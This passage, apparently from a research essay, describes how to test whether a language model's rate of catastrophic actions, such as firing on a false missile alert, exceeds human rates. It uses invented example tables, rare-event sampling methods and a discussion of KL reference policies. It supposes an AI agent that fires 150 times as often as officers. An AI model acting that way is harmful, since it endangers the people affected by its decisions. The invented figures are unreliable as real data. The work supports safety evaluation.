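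A model may have memorised how a famous false alarm ended. To check for this, researchers can change the names, dates and places and see whether the model's probabilities change. Hu and colleagues argue that predicting the spread of many people's answers largely avoids this problem. Their argument applies less to a single incident, which has only one outcome to memorise.

Here are the invented results, averaged over the 16 prompts for each framing.

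| Source | Check again | Report | Raise alert | Fire | Firing compared with officers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human record | 60% | 35% | 4.98% | 0.02% | 1 |
| Model, incident log | 55% | 36% | 8.8% | 0.2% | 10 times |
| Model, court record | 45% | 30% | 17% | 8% | 400 times |
| Model, news report | 42% | 33% | 21% | 4% | 200 times |
| Model, novel | 30% | 33% | 25% | 12% | 600 times |
| Model, message to AI agent | 50% | 30% | 17% | 3% | 150 times |

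### Step 4: compare the model with the record

No single measure is enough. The next table shows the results of applying five of the measures to two of the framings and to an imaginary model that copies the officers but raises the alert level whenever an officer would have fired.

| Measure | Incident log | Message to AI agent | Officers without the shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error for firing | 0.18 points | 2.98 points | 0.02 points |
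| Model's firing rate ÷ human rate | 10 | 150 | 0 |
| KL(human ‖ model), nats | 0.014 | 0.10 | infinite |
| KL(model ‖ human), nats | 0.017 | 0.22 | 0.0002 |
| SimBench-style score | 89 | 67 | almost 100 |

Researchers calculate the calibration error by sorting the warnings into groups by the model's predicted probability of firing. They compare the average prediction in each group with the share of officers who fired, then average the differences. There is only one group here, so the error is the difference between the overall predicted and actual rates of firing. An error of only 0.18 percentage points here means a tenfold difference in the number of shots.

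The ratio of firing rates makes that error obvious, but it ignores all other actions, so a model could have a perfect ratio and never report anything to headquarters. The ratio also depends heavily on the rare cases in the record. Given the confidence interval for the human rate, the ratio of 150 could be anywhere from about 60 to 550.

The two KL divergences weight errors differently. KL(human ‖ model) weights each action by how often people take it, so an act that people almost never commit barely affects it. It is also infinite for the safest model in the table, because that model gives zero probability to something people occasionally do. KL(model ‖ human) weights actions by the model's own probabilities. In the message to the AI agent, firing accounts for 0.15 of the 0.22 nats. But this divergence can still be small when the model makes a large error on a rare act, as in the incident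 log.

SimBench's score uses total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For one question, it is

100 × (1 − distance from model to people / distance from uniform choice to people).

The published version divides by an average over each dataset to avoid dividing by zero. In the example, the AI agent scores 67, far above the best real model's 40.8 on SimBench, even though the agent fires 150 times as often as it should. A developer choosing a reference for crises should therefore give priority to the ratio for the most serious act and use the other measures to find different problems.

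### How many samples a rare act needs

If researchers sample n continuations and nobody fires in any of them, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. This follows from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 at that confidence therefore takes about 30,000 samples in which nobody fires.

Ruling out a firing rate above the officers' 0.02% takes about 15,000 samples with no shots. A model that fires exactly as often as the officers would fire three times on average in that many samples, so it would have only a 5% chance of passing. Even a model that fires a tenth as often would fail about a quarter of the time. The same arithmetic applies to the human record. If the air force had logged only 500 warnings and no shots, its officers' true rate could be as high as 0.6%.

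A classifier's errors can also badly distort the result. If it mistakes one calm continuation in 1,000 for a shooting, the measured shooting rate will be five times the officers' rate even if the model never produces a shooting. People should read every continuation the classifier marks as a shooting.

A developer who has access to token probabilities can read the probability of a decision token directly instead of estimating it from samples. Free text and longer tasks still require sampling, but several recent methods reduce the number of samples needed.

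Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of a model by adding a vector to its internal activations, which makes harmful answers more common. They sample from that version and weight each harmful sample by the text's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. Suppose 100 of 500 samples end with the officer firing, and the weights of those 100 average 0.001. The estimated rate for the original model is then 100 × 0.001 / 500, or 0.02%.

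This method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The tests used instruction-tuned models, but a developer could presumably steer a base model towards violence in the same way. The main danger is that the estimate will usually be too low if the unsafe version rarely produces some kind of harmful text that the original sometimes produces.

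Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid the unsafe version. They pause generation at intervals and group the unfinished texts by how likely each seems to lead to the event. Then they copy texts in the sparse groups, drop some from the crowded ones, and adjust each text's weight to keep the estimate unbiased. Researchers can also reuse the samples if they later decide to count warning shots as firing. But for an event with a probability of about 1.2 in 100,000, the best variant of the method was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling, and grouping the texts poorly made the method worse than direct sampling. Estimates from separate runs also varied by more than the probability itself.

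A related approach breaks a rare event into more common stages. If one in ten responses reaches the first of four increasingly serious stages, and one in ten of the responses at each stage reaches the next, then one in 10,000 reaches the last. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this approach to estimate how often prompts cause extremely long or repetitive answers, with as few as 200 evaluations. Their method doesn't need access to a model's weights, but it draws prompts from an artificial distribution, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

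These methods can fail without obvious signs. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested several on small models and found that some return an estimate of zero when they can't find the event. The best method depended on whether underestimating or overestimating was worse. For a reference policy, underestimating is worse, so a method that tends to overestimate is safer. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, describe further techniques from physics and chemistry that could be adapted.

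This sampling covers only prompts that researchers thought of. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from the probabilities measured on a set of test queries to the risk across a much larger number of deployment queries. The forecast is good only if the test queries resemble those in deployment, which seems doubtful for a new kind of crisis.

### Step 5: find the cause of the gap

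Comparing the framings gives the first clues. In the example, the model fires 60 times as often in the novel as in the incident log, so it has learned that officers behave differently in fiction. It also fires 15 times as often when the prompt addresses an AI agent. Stories about people, stories about AIs, or confusion about the task could each have caused that increase.

The option to repaint the control room helps separate these causes. Suppose the model chooses it 0.1% of the time in the incident log and 0.5% of the time in the message to the AI agent. If confusion leads the model to choose firing about as often as repainting, it explains half of the 0.2% firing rate in the log but only a sixth of the 3% rate in the message.

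Retraining small open models without fiction or news, as in the missing experiment described earlier, would directly test the effect of the training text. Published tools would help find the pages to remove. Wettig and colleagues' format labels include news articles and creative writing. Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, trained classifiers to score three-sentence passages for features such as conflict, emotion and causation. They scored about 13 million passages from Dolma, an open collection of three trillion tokens, and concluded that choosing text by its source is too crude.

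Their scores could help find news written like a thriller. But an accurate account of a missile alert also contains a lot of conflict, so a filter that used only the conflict score would remove sober reports too.

Each model that Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. In their experiments, adding good documents only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit. Removing fiction only from the last tenth would be a weaker test, because the model would already have learned from fiction in the first nine-tenths. Tice and colleagues also included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions so that their base models would know the format, a precaution worth copying.

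An experiment that needs less compute could adapt the method Wettig and colleagues used to choose their training text. For each way of dividing up the text, they trained 512 tiny models on different mixtures, then fitted a statistical model to predict which mixture would give the best results on standard tests. Researchers could instead fit it to predict the probability of a violent ending. Measured by parameters multiplied by training tokens, all 512 models together need less than 1% of the compute for one of Tice and colleagues' models. But each model has only 50 million parameters, so the results would probably reflect which words occur together more than how models make decisions.

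Suppose the larger retraining experiment goes ahead, and in the message to the AI agent, a small model trained on everything fires 5% of the time. Trained without fiction, it fires 2% of the time; without news, 4.5%; and without either, 1.8%. Removing fiction would have cut the odds of firing by a factor of about 2.6. If the same factor applied to the original model, which is only a guess, its firing rate would fall from 3% to about 1.2%, closing about 60% of the gap between the model and the officers. But 1.2% is still 60 times the officers' rate, so fiction couldn't be the only cause.

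### The probability that enters training

If the developer trains the AI agent with a KL penalty towards this model, the reference probability of firing is 3%. The 0.2% from the incident log is closer to human behaviour, but training won't use that figure. The developer also shouldn't subtract the part of the 3% that seems to come from confusion, because the penalty uses the model's probabilities whatever their cause.

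To reduce the probability of firing from 3% to one in a million, the reward for the other actions has to exceed the reward for firing by about 10.3β. Starting from the officers' 0.02%, the gap would be 5.3β. The 3% is an average, so some prompts may need a larger gap. If the probability of firing is 20% under the worst of the 16 wordings, that prompt needs a gap of 12.4β. If the developer uses a KL budget of 2 nats instead of a penalty, the event bound allows the agent to fire on up to 73% of warnings, compared with 31% for a reference that matches the officers.

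If the agent reasons in writing before it acts, the relevant probability is the share of complete responses that end in firing, and the developer has to estimate it by sampling. If the frozen reference is an instruction-tuned model, the developer has to run the whole test on that model instead of the base model.

### What the test can't settle

Some events, such as an AI running a missile battery, have no human record. Researchers could use the nearest human equivalent, such as officers doing the same job, but they would have to argue that it is close enough.

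Existing records can also be selective. Suppose the air force logged only the warnings that reached a senior officer, and junior staff dismissed nine others without firing for each one logged. The true rate of firing would be 0.002%, and the AI agent's 3% would be 1,500 times too high instead of 150. Researchers can repeat the comparison with the highest and lowest plausible human rates, and in this example the model fails with both.

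Short answers may not predict what an agent does over a long task. In Solopova and colleagues' simulations, the chat models chose the same action as the students in 25% to 54% of first-round decisions. In the second round, they did so in only 16% to 33% of decisions and chose more severe actions than in the first. Testing a single decision about a radar warning could therefore miss a problem that appears after a day of threats and replies. Testing whole episodes would help, but human records rarely contain every message and decision in a crisis.

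### Typical or ideal conduct

The test compares what a model does with what people typically do. Shapira and colleagues distinguish this descriptive standard from a normative one, which concerns what people ought to do. The descriptive standard is the right one for a system that has to predict how a crowd or a rival government will react, but a system that makes the decision itself gains nothing by copying the average officer's mistakes.

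Ideal conduct is harder to measure, because somebody has to decide what it is. Experts could review each incident and choose the best action, but they may disagree. They should also judge the officer's action only by what the officer knew at the time. Otherwise they might praise an officer who had bad reasons but guessed correctly.

A one-sided standard seems best for a reference policy. The model may commit the gravest act less often than people do, but not more often, and its other choices should be reasonably close to those of competent people. The imaginary model that copied the officers but never fired would pass easily. Where doing nothing can also be catastrophic, as when a dam is about to fail, the standard should also limit how often the model fails to warn people.

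Even the human rate may be too high a limit for a system that acts more often than people do. An air force that receives 1,000 ambiguous warnings a year and fires on 0.02% of them fires about once every five years. A system that handles 100,000 warnings a year at the same rate fires 20 times a year. To fire only once every five years, it would need a rate of two in a million, and confirming that by direct sampling would take about 1.5 million samples in which it never fires.
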